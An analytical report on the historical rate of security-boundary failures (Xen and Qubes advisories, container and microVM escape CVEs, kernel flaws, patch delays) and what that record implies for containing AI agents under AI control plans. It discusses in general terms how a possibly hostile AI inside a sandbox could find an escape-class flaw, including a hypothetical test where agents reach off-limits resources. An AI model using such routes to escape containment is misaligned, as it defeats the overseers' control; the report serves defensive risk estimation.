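# How often security boundaries have been breached, and what the record implies for AI control

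## What an enforcement boundary is and how its failures are counted

An enforcement boundary is a mechanism outside a computer program that limits what the program can reach, whatever the program tries to do. Web browsers put one around every page so that its code cannot read files on the user's disk. Cloud companies put stronger ones around their customers' workloads because strangers' programs run side by side on the same machines. AI agents now write and run their own code, and developers use the same mechanisms to restrict them. Keeping an AI system inside one or more enforcement boundaries is usually called containment.

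A breach occurs when something inside a boundary reaches what the operator meant the boundary to block, whatever the cause. An escape is a breach in which code inside a sandbox or virtual machine gains control over the host, the computer on which the sandbox runs. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), which presents a sandbox for AI coding agents on Apple computers, separates a "south" boundary between the agent and its host from a "north" boundary between the agent and every other machine. An agent that finds an open route to the internet has crossed the north boundary, which is a breach but not an escape, because the host is untouched.

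### Why plans for AI control lean on a boundary

AI control refers to measures meant to keep the use of an AI system safe even if the system is working against its overseers. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes it as safeguards that prevent harm from an AI even if the AI is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers did not intend. *AI Integrity* (2026), which deals with models that someone has secretly tampered with, lists sandboxing as a control technique, along with real-time monitoring and restricting the system to narrow tasks.

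Unlike a monitor, an enforcement boundary doesn't have to recognise bad actions to work. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026), a proposal for how to build test environments for AI, gives the example of a network rule, which can block connections to the public internet without any understanding of what the agent is planning. This is useful when the agent may be more capable than whatever is monitoring it.

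Lu also explains how the outer boundary can become the main protection. Testers sometimes relax the safeguards inside a sandbox to see behaviour that those safeguards would suppress, which leaves the outer boundary to protect everyone else. Shutting the agent down afterwards may not undo changes it has already made to another organisation's system or recover information it has sent out. Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, ASD (2026), advises organisations to isolate their agents as one of several overlapping layers of protection. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) assumes that when AI companies use their own models internally, at least some agents run under restrictions of this kind, and that the restrictions may have gaps.

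A boundary that is external to an agent can still have flaws. A hypervisor, the software that runs several virtual machines on one computer and keeps them apart, is external in the sense that the agent does not run it, but it has bugs, and the processor it runs on has design errors. Security engineers use the term trusted computing base for everything that has to work correctly for the isolation to hold. This usually includes more than the sandbox product itself.

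Qubes OS, a desktop operating system that keeps applications in separate virtual machines, is a well-documented case. Its developers deliberately keep their own share of the privileged code small. De Gregorio (2026), in *Qubes OS Security in the Public Record*, sorted the 109 security bulletins that the project published between 2011 and August 2025 and found that 87 concerned parts that other people supply, chiefly the Xen hypervisor and the processor. The processor alone accounted for 24. Processor flaws are a particular problem for a plan with several layers of protection, because a single flaw can defeat all the layers that run on the same chip. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

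*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) includes mathematical proofs about containment measures in its research agenda, but reports that such methods are not yet practical for the most advanced AI systems. Until a boundary can be proven to hold, anyone deciding how far to trust it has to look at how boundaries have performed in the past.

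### The kinds of boundary

A program can do very little without the kernel, the core of the operating system. To open a file or send data, it sends the kernel a request, called a system call. Different kinds of boundary differ largely in which kernel handles these requests.

A browser sandbox shares the most with its host. The page's code runs on the user's operating system, including its kernel, in a process that the browser has stripped of most permissions. The browser's script engine adds its own checks. Both protections are software on the same machine as the user's files.

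A container is an isolated environment that shares the host's operating system kernel. Each container has its own files and its own view of what is running, and the shared kernel maintains all of those views. *Tracekit Box* (2026), describing another agent sandbox, notes the drawback that a kernel bug in one container is a bug in all of them. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compared five products that developers use to run AI-written code. Its checks included which kernel was visible from inside each product. In the container product, it was the host's kernel, with the same version string.

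A userspace kernel is an ordinary program that stands in for the real kernel. The best-known one, gVisor, intercepts the system calls of the code inside it, answers most of them itself and makes only a limited set of its own to the host. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for AI agents in healthcare, places gVisor between the agents' containers and the host kernel, which adds roughly 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that gVisor's process could make 84 different system calls to the host, against more than 400 for the container product, although a default setting in that product switches off the filter that Docker, the standard container software, would normally apply. Moore and Zenla (2025), in *Goldilocks Isolation*, are less impressed with gVisor because a shared kernel and file system remain underneath. They work for the company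 whose hypervisor-based alternative the paper presents, but their objection is compatible with the system call counts, since the fewer calls gVisor can make still reach the shared kernel.

A microVM is a small virtual machine with few emulated devices, meant to isolate a single workload. It has its own kernel, so an intruder who takes over that kernel controls only the guest and must still get through the software around it to reach the host. Firecracker, which Amazon Web Services uses to run its customers' code, is the standard example. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that its process could make 55 different system calls. Firecracker starts in a few hundred milliseconds at most, so an operator can give every job a fresh machine and discard it afterwards.

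A full virtual machine imitates an entire computer, including disk controllers, network cards and often a display. People usually rank it above the microVM, but the ranking is rough, because each imitated device adds host-side code that the guest can interact with. *From Hypervisor to Container* (Baviskar, Sanoj R and Nath, 2026), a survey of 118 papers, cites flaws in the code that imitates a graphics card and a network card. The hypervisor's design also matters. Xen runs directly on the hardware, whereas KVM, the hypervisor that Firecracker relies on, is part of Linux, so Moore and Zenla count the whole Linux kernel in its trusted computing base. Either way, the hypervisor is a single point of failure, because one successful escape can expose every virtual machine on the computer.

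A physically disconnected network, at the far end of the range, has no cable or radio link to anything outside. It shares neither a kernel nor a processor with the outside world. The people who work there still cross the boundary, and they carry in disks, equipment and updates. The machines inside share a network, so disconnection protects the outside world better than it protects those machines from one another. It also removes much of what makes an agent useful, which is a large part of why operators settle for weaker boundaries.

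### From a published flaw to a breached installation

Most of the public evidence about these boundaries consists of records of flaws. A CVE is an entry in the public catalogue of known software and hardware flaws, and the supplier of the affected product often issues it. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), issuers should count insecure factory settings as a flaw, but not a well-documented change by an authorised user. A misconfiguration is a boundary set up so that it permits what its operator meant to forbid. When the operator made the mistake, there will normally be no CVE for it, so the catalogue omits this category of breach by design.

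An advisory is a supplier's notice telling users about a flaw and what to do. One advisory can cover several flaws. The 109 Qubes bulletins, for example, cover 147 separate issues by De Gregorio's rough count. Many companies also run a bounty programme, which rewards people for finding flaws and reporting them responsibly, as IBM's *What is CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures)?* explains. Suppliers often keep a reported flaw secret until they have a patch, the corrected version of the software. If someone uses or demonstrates the flaw before a fix is available, it is called a zero-day.

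A patch protects only those who install it. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that when researchers and developers coordinated the disclosure of a flaw, the developers of the underlying isolation software typically released a fix the same day. Some sandbox products that rely on that software were up to date, but one was more than 471 days behind.

With that vocabulary it is possible to separate five events that people loosely call a breach. They form a sort of ladder.

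At the lowest level, a failure is a published flaw. The number of published flaws depends heavily on how hard people have looked. Baviskar and colleagues describe an automated testing tool that found 35 previously unknown flaws in two virtual machine products, 17 of which received CVEs. The tool added to the record without making the products any less secure. De Gregorio states that a count of advisories measures the public record and does not directly measure hidden flaws, attacks or compromised systems.

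The next level up is escape-class flaws, which are published flaws that could allow an escape, whether or not anyone has demonstrated one. Many flaws don't qualify because they only crash the host or leak some information. Deciding which ones do takes judgement. For example, Andronchik and Lokhmakov use the label "Escape (potential)" when an advisory describes a way to corrupt the hypervisor's memory but nobody has published a complete escape. Official sources can also disagree about how severe a flaw is. One flaw in Cloud Hypervisor has a severity of 7.2 out of 10 in GitHub's database and 9.1 in the central CVE record, because the two entries differ on whether an attacker could exploit it over a network.

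The third rung is an escape demonstrated in a laboratory or at a contest. This is much firmer evidence, though it still matters what counted as success. Baviskar and colleagues include attacks from one virtual machine on another under "escape". Moore and Zenla's attacker succeeds merely by seeing how much memory or processor time a neighbour is using. That would be a breach if the boundary was supposed to hide the information, but it doesn't give the attacker control of the host.

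The fourth rung is use in real attacks, and the evidence for it depends on somebody having noticed the attack. Figures from lower rungs tend to be presented as if they measured real attacks. Baviskar and colleagues write that 86.5% of attacks on rented cloud infrastructure originate inside virtual machines, and they attribute the figure to an analysis of 185 vulnerability reports. Because those reports describe flaws, they can't show where real attacks started, though they may show a good deal about where one could start.

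At the top level, a particular installation is breached, such as one company's server on a particular date. The breach can have any cause, including a stolen password or a careless setting. Lu lists misconfigured network boundaries and weak authentication among the things that went wrong in recent incidents during AI testing, and neither requires a flaw in a hypervisor.

An invented example shows how far apart the rungs can be. Imagine a hypervisor with 200,000 installations, and a single year in its life.

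| What someone counts | Number in the year |
|---|---|
| Published flaws | 30 |
| Flaws that could allow an escape | 6 |
| Flaws with a demonstrated escape | 2 |
| Flaws that attackers used | 1 |
| Breached installations | 52 |

Suppose attackers got into 12 of the 52 installations through the one flaw they used, and into the other 40 through network routes that operators had left open by mistake. A journalist could truthfully report 30 security holes that year, a competitor could report 52 breached customers, and the supplier could report one flaw used by attackers.

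The numbers shrink from row to row and then jump in the last one, for two reasons. The last row counts installations, while the others count flaws, and it includes breaches caused by misconfigurations, which don't appear in any earlier row. The stages also don't always happen in the order listed. In a zero-day attack, an installation can be breached some weeks before the flaw gets a CVE.

### Base rates and what to divide by

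A base rate is how often an event has happened in comparable past cases. To calculate one from a count of failures, an analyst must decide which past cases are comparable (the reference class) and how much opportunity for failure they contained (the exposure). Either choice can change the base rate more than any refinement of the count.

An operator who wants to run an AI agent inside a microVM could choose as the reference class all virtual machine products, only microVMs, the one product in question, or sandboxes of any kind that have held AI agents. As the class is narrowed to resemble the operator's case more closely, it has less history, and eventually none. Andronchik and Lokhmakov faced this problem with libkrun, a microVM engine with no published CVEs, and declined to rank it. Its developers had no automated testing programme for finding such flaws, and there was no academic study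 of it, so the absence of CVEs might only mean that nobody had looked.

The estimated rate also depends on which years are counted. Qubes published 12 bulletins from 2011 to 2014, about three a year, and 97 from 2015 to August 2025, about nine a year. A forecast based on the record at the end of 2014 would have been too low by a factor of three. De Gregorio finds no clear trend after 2018. Over ten yearly forecasts, the mean of the previous three years was off by an average of 2.67 bulletins, compared with 2.68 for the best of the specialised curves that researchers fit to such data. Ten forecasts are too few to prove the methods equal, but they give little reason to prefer the specialised curves.

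The denominator is exposure, which can be measured in several ways. A product-year is one product in use for one year, so four hypervisors in use for five years make twenty product-years. An installation-year is one copy running for one year. To compare the possible denominators, we can add two facts about the imaginary hypervisor. Both of its demonstrated escapes came from a contest in which five teams tried to escape. An AI company also ran 1,000 tests of agents inside it, and the agent reached something off limits in three of them.

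| Denominator | Result for the imaginary year | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Product-year | 6 escape-class flaws | How often will users of this software learn of a flaw that could let code out? |
| Attempt | 2 escapes in 5 tries | How often does a skilled, prepared attacker succeed? |
| Test run | 3 breaches in 1,000 runs | How often does a run of this kind end with the agent outside its limits? |
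| Installation-year | 52 breaches in 200,000, or about 1 in 3,800 | How likely is a typical installation to suffer a breach in a year? |

The figures of two in five and one in 3,800 describe the same software in the same year. The installation figure is so low partly because most of those installations would have been running ordinary programs, with nobody attacking them. That makes it sensible for an insurer but a poor guide for someone who plans to put a possibly hostile AI system inside, because that system could be attacking every day of the year.

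The figure per attempt is more relevant to that worry because it counts only cases where somebody tried. But teams have little reason to enter a contest until they have something that works, so the success rate among entrants will be higher than the rate among everyone who has looked for a way out. The figure also doesn't show how much effort went into each attempt, which could be an afternoon or several months.

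Breach rates per test run are the easiest figures to misread, even though they look like the most direct evidence about AI. In most runs the agent may never test the boundary. A rate of three breaches in 1,000 runs could mean that agents tried in three runs and always got through, or that they tried in 500 and nearly always failed. A new model more inclined to look for a way through would change the rate even if the hypervisor stayed the same. The rate is informative about the boundary itself only if the testers also report how many runs included an attempt.

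Counting installation-years requires knowing how many installations there are and how people use them. For AI coding agents, even basic facts about use are uncertain. Prasakis surveyed 80 people, 68 of whom used such agents, and found that fewer than 40% of those users ran them in a sandbox. Prasakis recruited the respondents through professional and university contacts and treats the result as anecdotal. The breach count is also incomplete because it omits breaches that nobody noticed, and careful intruders try to avoid detection.

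## Hypervisor flaws in fifteen years of Xen advisories

The Xen Project has published numbered security advisories for its hypervisor since 14 March 2011, and few security boundaries have a public record as long and orderly. The total number of advisories is a poor measure of any one user's exposure, because Xen has many optional features and runs on several kinds of processor, and hardly anyone uses all of it. The developers of Qubes OS therefore review every advisory and publish a verdict on whether it matters for a Qubes machine. Their verdicts allow a comparison between the flaws in Xen as a whole and those that mattered to one careful user.

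### How the Qubes team sorts the advisories

Qubes OS's *Xen security advisory (XSA) tracker* marks each advisory yes or no according to whether it affects the security of Qubes OS. If the effect is significant, the team also publishes a bulletin telling users what to do. The team marks an advisory no when the flaw allows only denial of service, meaning that a virtual machine could crash or freeze the computer but couldn't read or take over anything outside itself. This is nearly the right rule for a study of containment, because a crash doesn't let anything out of the virtual machine, although it could stop a monitor running on the same host. A yes can mean an information leak as well as control of the host, so the category is wider than escape-class flaws.

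De Gregorio found that by 27 January 2026 the tracker covered 464 advisories, 113 of which (24%) affected Qubes. Xen's numbering had reached XSA-479 by then, but the project never used or later withdrew most of the numbers missing from the tracker.

The team also sends out a notice with each batch of advisories, giving a reason for every no. From 27 January to 8 September 2026 the Xen Project published 37 advisories, XSA-477 to XSA-513. Sorted by those reasons, they look like this (for two of the 37, the reason comes from the advisory's title):

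| Verdict and reason | Advisories |
|---|---|
| Affects Qubes | 8 |
| Concerns a feature or component that Qubes doesn't use | 15 |
| Allows only denial of service | 8 |
| Has no effect outside a single virtual machine | 5 |
| Concerns Arm processors, on which Qubes doesn't run | 1 |

Configuration shortened the list more than anything else. An operator who enabled all of those features might have had up to 23 relevant advisories instead of 8, though some of the additional 15 probably allow only a crash.

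The batch of 28 July could be counted as anywhere from 1 to 20 flaws, depending on the method. *В Xen исправлены 20 уязвимостей* (2026), a report on a Russian Linux news site, counted 20 flaws in 13 advisories and said that 12 of them might let a virtual machine break out of its isolation. One of the most serious flaws concerned pygrub, a program that helps some virtual machines start up. Qubes doesn't use pygrub, and according to Qubes OS's *XSAs released on 2026-07-28* (2026), only four of the 13 advisories affected its users. The team dealt with all four in a single bulletin.

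Some of this protection is luck. In October 2025 the Xen Project disclosed flaws in its Viridian extensions, which help Windows run inside a virtual machine. The Qubes developers had meant to switch the extensions on, but Qubes OS's *XSAs released on 2025-10-21* (2025) explains that a bug caused other software to ignore the setting. If someone had fixed the bug a month earlier, the flaws might have affected Qubes. The tracker has the same "no" for this case as for a feature that the developers removed on purpose.

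Configuration can also create holes. Qubes OS's bulletins describe a firewall that mistakenly let through one type of internet traffic (2012) and insecure default network settings for disposable virtual machines (2019). Both weakened what Prasakis calls the north boundary, between the contained program and other machines. Another 2019 bulletin reports that a Xen fix had not worked in Qubes's configuration.

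### Flaws in processors and other borrowed parts

De Gregorio traced 87 of the 109 bulletins in the study to upstream parts, which Qubes takes from outside suppliers. That is 79.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 71.3% to 86.3%. De Gregorio sorted the bulletins by title, a crude method, but a check of 30 of them against the full text changed the main label of only one. Other ways of weighting the bulletins put the upstream share between 79% and 83%.

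The remaining 22 bulletins concern Qubes's own code, which is small, but its flaws can still be serious. Qubes OS's *Qubes Security Bulletin 118* (2026) describes a flaw in a tool for copying files out of dom0, the privileged virtual machine that administers the computer. A hostile virtual machine could have used the flaw to run code in dom0, but only if the user copied a file from dom0 to that virtual machine.

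Processor flaws deserve separate attention because no hypervisor can do without the processor. Of the 24 processor bulletins in the study, 23 concern transient execution or microcode, the low-level software inside the chip. To save time, a modern processor guesses which instructions come next and runs them early. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but this transient execution can leave traces in the hardware that code in one virtual machine can sometimes use to learn another's secrets. All 23 bulletins date from 2018 or later, and they make up almost a third of the 73 that Qubes published from 2018 to August 2025. De Gregorio attributes them to waves of outside research into processors and sees no sign that the Qubes developers had become less careful.

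Most of these flaws can cause a breach by leaking data, but they don't let code escape a virtual machine. Linux Compatible's *QSB-113*, a bulletin from May 2026, describes an exception in AMD's Zen 2 chips, a flaw that could let malicious code escape and gain full kernel privileges. Intel chips and AMD's other designs don't have this flaw. Two servers running the same software can therefore differ in whether malicious code can escape, and an operator who rents computers from a cloud company may not know which chips those computers use.

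A plan that assumes a flaw is gone on the day of its patch will sometimes be wrong, because patches can fail. Hypervisor developers can't repair a chip, but they can load new microcode from the manufacturer or change their own software to work around the problem. Both have gone wrong. In November 2023 the Xen Project announced that its fixes for two processor flaws were not fully effective, and in April 2024 it corrected the logic of the same fixes again. Between those dates, Qubes warned in a bulletin that one version of the dom0 kernel wasn't loading microcode updates at all. Fixes for ordinary software flaws can fail too, and one Xen advisory from 2020 covers a fault that an earlier security fix had introduced.

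### How steady the rate was before 2026

Several of De Gregorio's statistical methods date the jump in Qubes bulletins to the first quarter of 2015. Bulletins appeared 2.82 times as often afterwards (95% interval 1.55 to 5.14). The date is less certain than the jump itself, since the study's model assigns a probability of 26% to that quarter and 56% to the nine months ending with it.

The study doesn't identify a cause for the rise in Qubes bulletins from 3 in 2013 to 11 in 2015. A surge in Xen flaws is unlikely to explain it, because the Xen Project published 48 advisories in each of those years, counted by release date and excluding three older advisories that it reissued. Several of the new bulletins concerned tools that Qubes itself supplies, such as its clipboard and its way of copying files between virtual machines. It seems more likely that people had begun to examine Qubes more closely,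 or that its developers had become more willing to publish.

With only full years in the model, the estimated trend after 2018 is almost exactly zero. Including the incomplete year 2025 produces a decline of about 6% a year, which could still be due to chance. Qubes published no more bulletins after August 2025 and finished the year with only three.

De Gregorio tested specialised curves known as growth models, which usually assume that a product has a limited stock of flaws, so discoveries slow as searchers use it up. These models forecast no better than a three-year average, and their estimates of how many flaws remain are even less useful. The model that best fits the bulletins predicts an eventual total of about 241, but the interval runs from 160 to 729, so by August 2025 Qubes might have published two-thirds of its eventual bulletins or less than a sixth.

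The flat rate also hides a large increase in the share of advisories that affected Qubes. When the Qubes OS team launched its *Xen Security Advisory (XSA) Tracker* in spring 2017, it reported that 17 of the 203 advisories published so far, or 8.4%, had affected Qubes. Subtracting those figures from De Gregorio's leaves 96 of 261, or 36.8%, for the period from then until January 2026, more than four times the earlier share.

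Processor flaws account for part of the increase, since a careful configuration gives little protection against them. But the team's practice may also have changed. A bulletin from June 2017 has "unresearched impact" in its title, which suggests that the developers had started to warn about flaws before anybody knew what an attacker could do with them. Two bulletins from September and October of that year together named 12 Xen advisories, compared with 17 in the whole period up to the launch. Without the team's reasoning for each verdict, we can't tell how much of the increase reflects worse flaws, but the overall figure of 24% shouldn't be treated as a constant.

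### What changed in 2026

De Gregorio's figures stop just before an unusual year. Here are the advisories by release date, leaving out unused and withdrawn numbers, alongside the Qubes bulletins:

| Year | Xen advisories | Qubes bulletins |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 29 | 9 |
| 2019 | 27 | 11 |
| 2020 | 47 | 7 |
| 2021 | 32 | 11 |
| 2022 | 33 | 13 |
| 2023 | 23 | 11 |
| 2024 | 19 | 8 |
| 2025 | 10 | 3 |
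| 2026, to 28 July | 32 | 7 |
| 2026, to 28 November | up to 59 | 16 |

The last row is based on advisory numbers. Intruder's *CVE-2026-119783* shows that the Xen Project had reached XSA-535 and Qubes had reached bulletin 125 by late November. Some of the 59 Xen numbers may be unused or still secret, so the true count could be lower. The numbers are also only a rough guide to dates. For example, XSA-115 falls between advisories from the winter of 2014–15, but the project published it in December 2020.

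The quiet period is clearly over for Xen as a whole. The project averaged between 27 and 28 advisories a year from 2018 to 2025 and passed that figure before the end of July 2026. CERT-FR's *Multiples vulnérabilités dans Xen* (2026), a notice from the French government's computer emergency team, lists eight more advisories from 13 October alone and reports that some of the flaws could let an attacker run code or gain privileges.

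The change came later for Qubes, because until early September the extra advisories mostly concerned things its users don't have. Qubes OS's *XSAs released on 2026-04-28* (2026) reviewed six advisories and found that none affected Qubes, and Qubes OS's *XSAs released on 2026-09-08* (2026) found the same for five more. Eight advisories did affect Qubes in just over eight months, which is close to the average of about 11 a year since spring 2017. Seven bulletins by the end of July was also an ordinary pace.

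Then nine more bulletins appeared in four months. The three-year average that did well in De Gregorio's test would have predicted about seven for 2026. The actual count is at least 16, so the prediction would have been off by almost nine, compared with an average error of 2.67 before. If bulletins arrived independently at the 2018–2025 average of nine a year, chance would produce 16 or more in about one year in forty. De Gregorio found that the yearly variation fitted that kind of random arrival reasonably well. So the stable rate has probably ended for Qubes too, though a single year can't show whether 2026 is the start of a higher rate or a temporary burst. Forecasters would do better to plan for both possibilities in 2027 than to average them.

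### Compromises and undiscovered flaws

Neither list shows how many computers attackers broke into, since even a "yes" in the tracker means only that a Qubes machine had the flaw. According to the tracker's notes, an up-to-date installation is extremely unlikely to be vulnerable to anything on the list, because the team nearly always releases the patch together with the bulletin.

That is slightly optimistic for the ordinary user. Except in urgent cases, Qubes keeps security updates in a testing channel for about two weeks before releasing them to everyone else. De Gregorio checked five bulletins from 2019 to 2025, and all of them described this arrangement. Someone who takes only the stable updates could spend up to 20 weeks of the year with a published flaw unpatched if there are ten bulletins, or 32 weeks if there are 16. These are upper limits, because not every bulletin concerns a way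 out of a virtual machine and the two-week periods sometimes overlap. An operator can remove this weakness by updating faster.

Updating doesn't protect against flaws that nobody has found. On 3 November 2026 the Xen Project published XSA-523, which covers two flaws. The Hacker News' *Xen Hypervisor Flaws Let One Malicious VM Read and Write Any Other* (2026) reports that they let a malicious virtual machine read and write other virtual machines' memory, including dom0's. Code that can rewrite dom0's memory can take over the host, so these are escape-class flaws. Duggan's *A Xen Flaw Found by Anthropic's Claude Lets One Guest VM Read* (2026) reports that they affect every version since Xen 4.6, which came out in October 2015, and that the patch is the only remedy.

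Other old flaws besides XSA-523 surfaced in 2026. One of the four July advisories that affected Qubes concerns code in every version since Xen 4.2, released in 2012. A flaw in XSA-535 goes back to Xen 4.7, released in 2016, on computers with Intel processors. All three flaws were present throughout the years when the rate of Qubes bulletins looked stable, but the counts for those years didn't include them.

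These flaws were most likely found because somebody looked harder or in a new way. Duggan's title credits Claude, Anthropic's AI model, with finding XSA-523, though that doesn't establish who found the other flaws of 2026. A new kind of searcher would explain why flaws of such different ages were found within months of one another, which a recent decline in the quality of Xen's code would not. The rise in the count may even be good for operators who patch promptly, since each advisory lets them fix a flaw that was already there.

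The figure of about ten bulletins a year therefore measures how often flaws were discovered. The lists give only a minimum for how often a carefully configured Xen system contained a flaw. By that minimum, every current version of Xen had at least one escape-class flaw every day from October 2015 until the patch of November 2026.

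## Published escapes from containers and lightweight virtual machines

Developers who build sandboxes for AI agents tend to use lighter software than Xen. The comparison by Andronchik and Lokhmakov covers five such engines, meaning the software that does the isolating rather than the products built around it for customers to install. Far fewer flaws have been published for these engines than for Xen, so how an analyst classifies a single flaw can change the result.

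### The five engines

runc is the program that sets up and starts containers. Docker, Podman and Kubernetes, the standard tools for running containers, all use runc by default, according to CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025), a post from the industry body behind Kubernetes.

gVisor is Google's userspace kernel. The company runs several of its own cloud services on it, as Google Cloud's *gVisor* explains, and offers it to Kubernetes customers as an option called GKE Sandbox.

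Firecracker, which Amazon Web Services develops, and Cloud Hypervisor both use KVM to create microVMs. Firecracker comes with a program called the jailer, which confines the Firecracker process on the host in case somebody breaks out of the microVM. libkrun is a library that other programs can use to create microVMs.

### Eleven flaws in two years

Andronchik and Lokhmakov looked for CVEs published between 20 May 2024 and 20 May 2026. They searched OSV (a database of flaws in open-source software), GitHub's advisories, the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the central CVE record, the Linux kernel's CVE mailing list, and suppliers' own trackers.

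They then sorted the flaws by impact into five classes, using a scheme from the gVisor project. An escape crosses the boundary to the host, while a host leak only discloses information about the host. Two classes cover denial of service, one for crashing or stalling the host and the other for doing the same to a neighbouring sandbox. The fifth, internal escalation, covers gaining extra privileges without leaving the sandbox.

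| Engine | Type | CVEs | Escape-class | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| runc | Container | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| gVisor | Userspace kernel | 3 | 0 | 2 host leaks, 1 internal escalation |
| Firecracker | MicroVM | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Cloud Hypervisor | MicroVM | 2 | 1 | 1 host leak |
| libkrun | MicroVM | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The result for runc fits its longer history. Over the project's eleven years, 13 of its 16 CVEs were escapes, or about 1.2 escapes a year. The proportion is high because runc's main function is to set up the container boundary, so a security bug in it is likely to allow an escape.

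Three of runc's four recent flaws, all published on 5 November 2025, involve errors in how runc sets up a container's file systems. Andronchik and Lokhmakov trace at least three older runc flaws to the same area. Fixing the individual bugs evidently hasn't removed their source, so a forecaster should expect more. Another file system flaw appeared in June 2026, after the study ended. Sarai (2026) announced it for the runc project in *CVE-2026-41579* as a low-severity problem that lets a malicious container image interfere with the host's files in limited ways.

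According to AWS's *CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565, CVE-2025-52881* (2025), the November flaws arise when a new container starts. An agent that can define and launch its own containers therefore has more opportunity to exploit them than one working inside a container someone else started. AWS also says that it doesn't consider containers a security boundary and never relies on them to separate customers.

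gVisor had no escape-class flaw in the window, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov found only one in its whole history, from 2018. That is the best record of the four engines that have one.

Firecracker's two entries look less serious on inspection. The first, from January 2026, was a flaw in the jailer that let a user overwrite files on the host under certain circumstances, according to AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026). The suggested workaround is to restrict the jailer's folder to trusted users of the host, so code inside a microVM would probably have needed another way out first.

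The second flaw, in April, was a memory error in an optional method of connecting devices. The AI company Anthropic reported it. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) explains that an attacker would need full control of the guest and further conditions, such as a custom guest kernel, to run code on the host, and that Firecracker leaves the option off by default. Neither flaw affected AWS's own services.

These are Firecracker's first published escape-class flaws in at least five years. Andronchik and Lokhmakov call them the first ever published, but their own list includes a potential escape from before 2021.

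The Cloud Hypervisor flaw, published on 14 May 2026, is more worrying because it affected the default configuration. It was a memory error in the code that imitates a disk, and according to the advisory, an attacker could develop it into a full escape. A member of the Qubes OS security team found it by auditing the code by hand. It is the first flaw on record in Cloud Hypervisor that could allow an escape. As of late May 2026, nobody had published a complete escape using the Firecracker or Cloud Hypervisor flaws.

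The table therefore supports counts from three to seven. It lists seven escape-class flaws, or five without the jailer flaw and a 2024 runc flaw that Andronchik and Lokhmakov label "limited". The count falls to three if the three runc flaws of November 2025 are also treated as one event, since they shared a cause and a publication date. Five engines over two years make ten product-years, so the average is between 0.3 and 0.7 per product-year. That range doesn't describe any one engine very well, because the counts for runc and gVisor differ so much.

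### The kernel underneath

All five engines also depend on the Linux kernel, which the table leaves out. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found about 3,500 kernel CVEs in the same two years, more than 300 times the total for the engines.

Much of that number comes from a reporting policy. Because almost any kernel bug might have security consequences that aren't obvious when it is fixed, the kernel's developers assign a CVE to any bug fix they identify as potentially relevant. The Linux kernel documentation's *CVEs* describes this policy as "overly cautious". The developers gained the right to issue their own CVEs in February 2024, according to jericho.blog's *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean* (2026), and by 2025 they issued more than anyone else, according to LWN's *Kroah-Hartman*. A given computer uses only a small part of the kernel's code, so a large share of these CVEs don't apply to it.

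Even so, the figure of 3,500 is probably too low. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, counted 2,308 kernel CVEs for the first half of 2026 alone, according to Linuxiac's *Linux Tops 2026 CVE Charts, Greg KH Says That's a Good Thing* (2026). Meissner (2026), who works for the Linux company SUSE, put the number for 2024 and 2025 at more than 4,500 in *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*, a reply to a discussion of 432 kernel CVEs that had appeared within 31 hours that July. The number of CVEs fixed per version is still rising, from an average of about 500 in the Linux 6 series to nearly 2,000 by September 2026, according to *Linux Kernel Approaches 2,000 Reported Vulnerabilities per Version* (2026).

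For containment, what matters is how many of these flaws code inside a sandbox can reach, and that depends on the type of engine.

Code in a container sends its system calls to the host's kernel, so any kernel flaw that an ordinary program can trigger is a possible way out. Five of Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* (2026), dated 30 April to 14 May, cover six kernel flaws that affected Google's Kubernetes service, and Google describes four of the six as possible container escapes. As with Xen, configuration made a large difference, and the default settings on Google's fully managed clusters blocked most of the six. Google still advises customers not to rely on containers as a boundary, because "container breakout vulnerabilities are very common".

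gVisor handles most system calls itself, so the host kernel never sees them. All five bulletins state that the flaws didn't affect workloads in GKE Sandbox. This is better evidence for gVisor than its short list of CVEs, because the protection worked against serious flaws in somebody else's code.

A microVM runs its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel doesn't expose the host. Andronchik and Lokhmakov conclude that a flaw in the host's kernel leads to an escape only if the software around the microVM also has a bug. That is mostly right, but KVM is part of the host's kernel and guests interact with it directly, so a flaw in KVM could be enough on its own.

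A KVM flaw called Januscape was an exception in July 2026. It affects Intel and AMD computers that allow nested virtualization (running virtual machines inside virtual machines). Arnold (2026) warns in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*, a post on the Ubuntu Linux blog, that a guest could crash the host and might be able to take it over. Somebody had already demonstrated the crash publicly, but Arnold didn't confirm reports of a full escape. The attack doesn't require a bug in Firecracker or Cloud Hypervisor. Turning off nested virtualization removes the danger, and cloud customers whose providers don't allow nesting were never exposed.

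Counting flaws by engine misses those in the software around it. In June 2026 Google Cloud announced five flaws in containerd, the program that manages containers on each machine and uses runc or gVisor to run them. Some could give an attacker control of the host. The flaws affected every configuration of Google Cloud's service, and the company notes that containerd does some of the vulnerable work before it starts gVisor. An attacker would need permission to create containers in the cluster, which confined code normally lacks.

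OSV's *CVE-2026-47243* (2026) describes a more direct case from August 2026 in Kata Containers, a product that runs containers inside lightweight virtual machines. A guest with full privileges could use one of Kata's file-sharing arrangements to gain full privileges on the host. The flaw was in Kata's own software, so a search for any of the five engines would miss it.

### How long fixes take to arrive

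An engine's developers usually release the fix when they announce the flaw, but people further along the supply chain are often much slower to apply it. The delays below run from the public announcement, and "at least" means the fix was still missing when Andronchik and Lokhmakov checked in May 2026.

| Who had to supply the fix | Flaw | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of runc, Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor | All 24 CVEs on record | Same day, except for one runc flaw (26 days) |
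| AWS | Three runc flaws, November 2025 | 0 to 20 days, depending on the service |
| Google Cloud | Kernel flaws in three bulletins, April and May 2026 | 4, 44 and 63 days |
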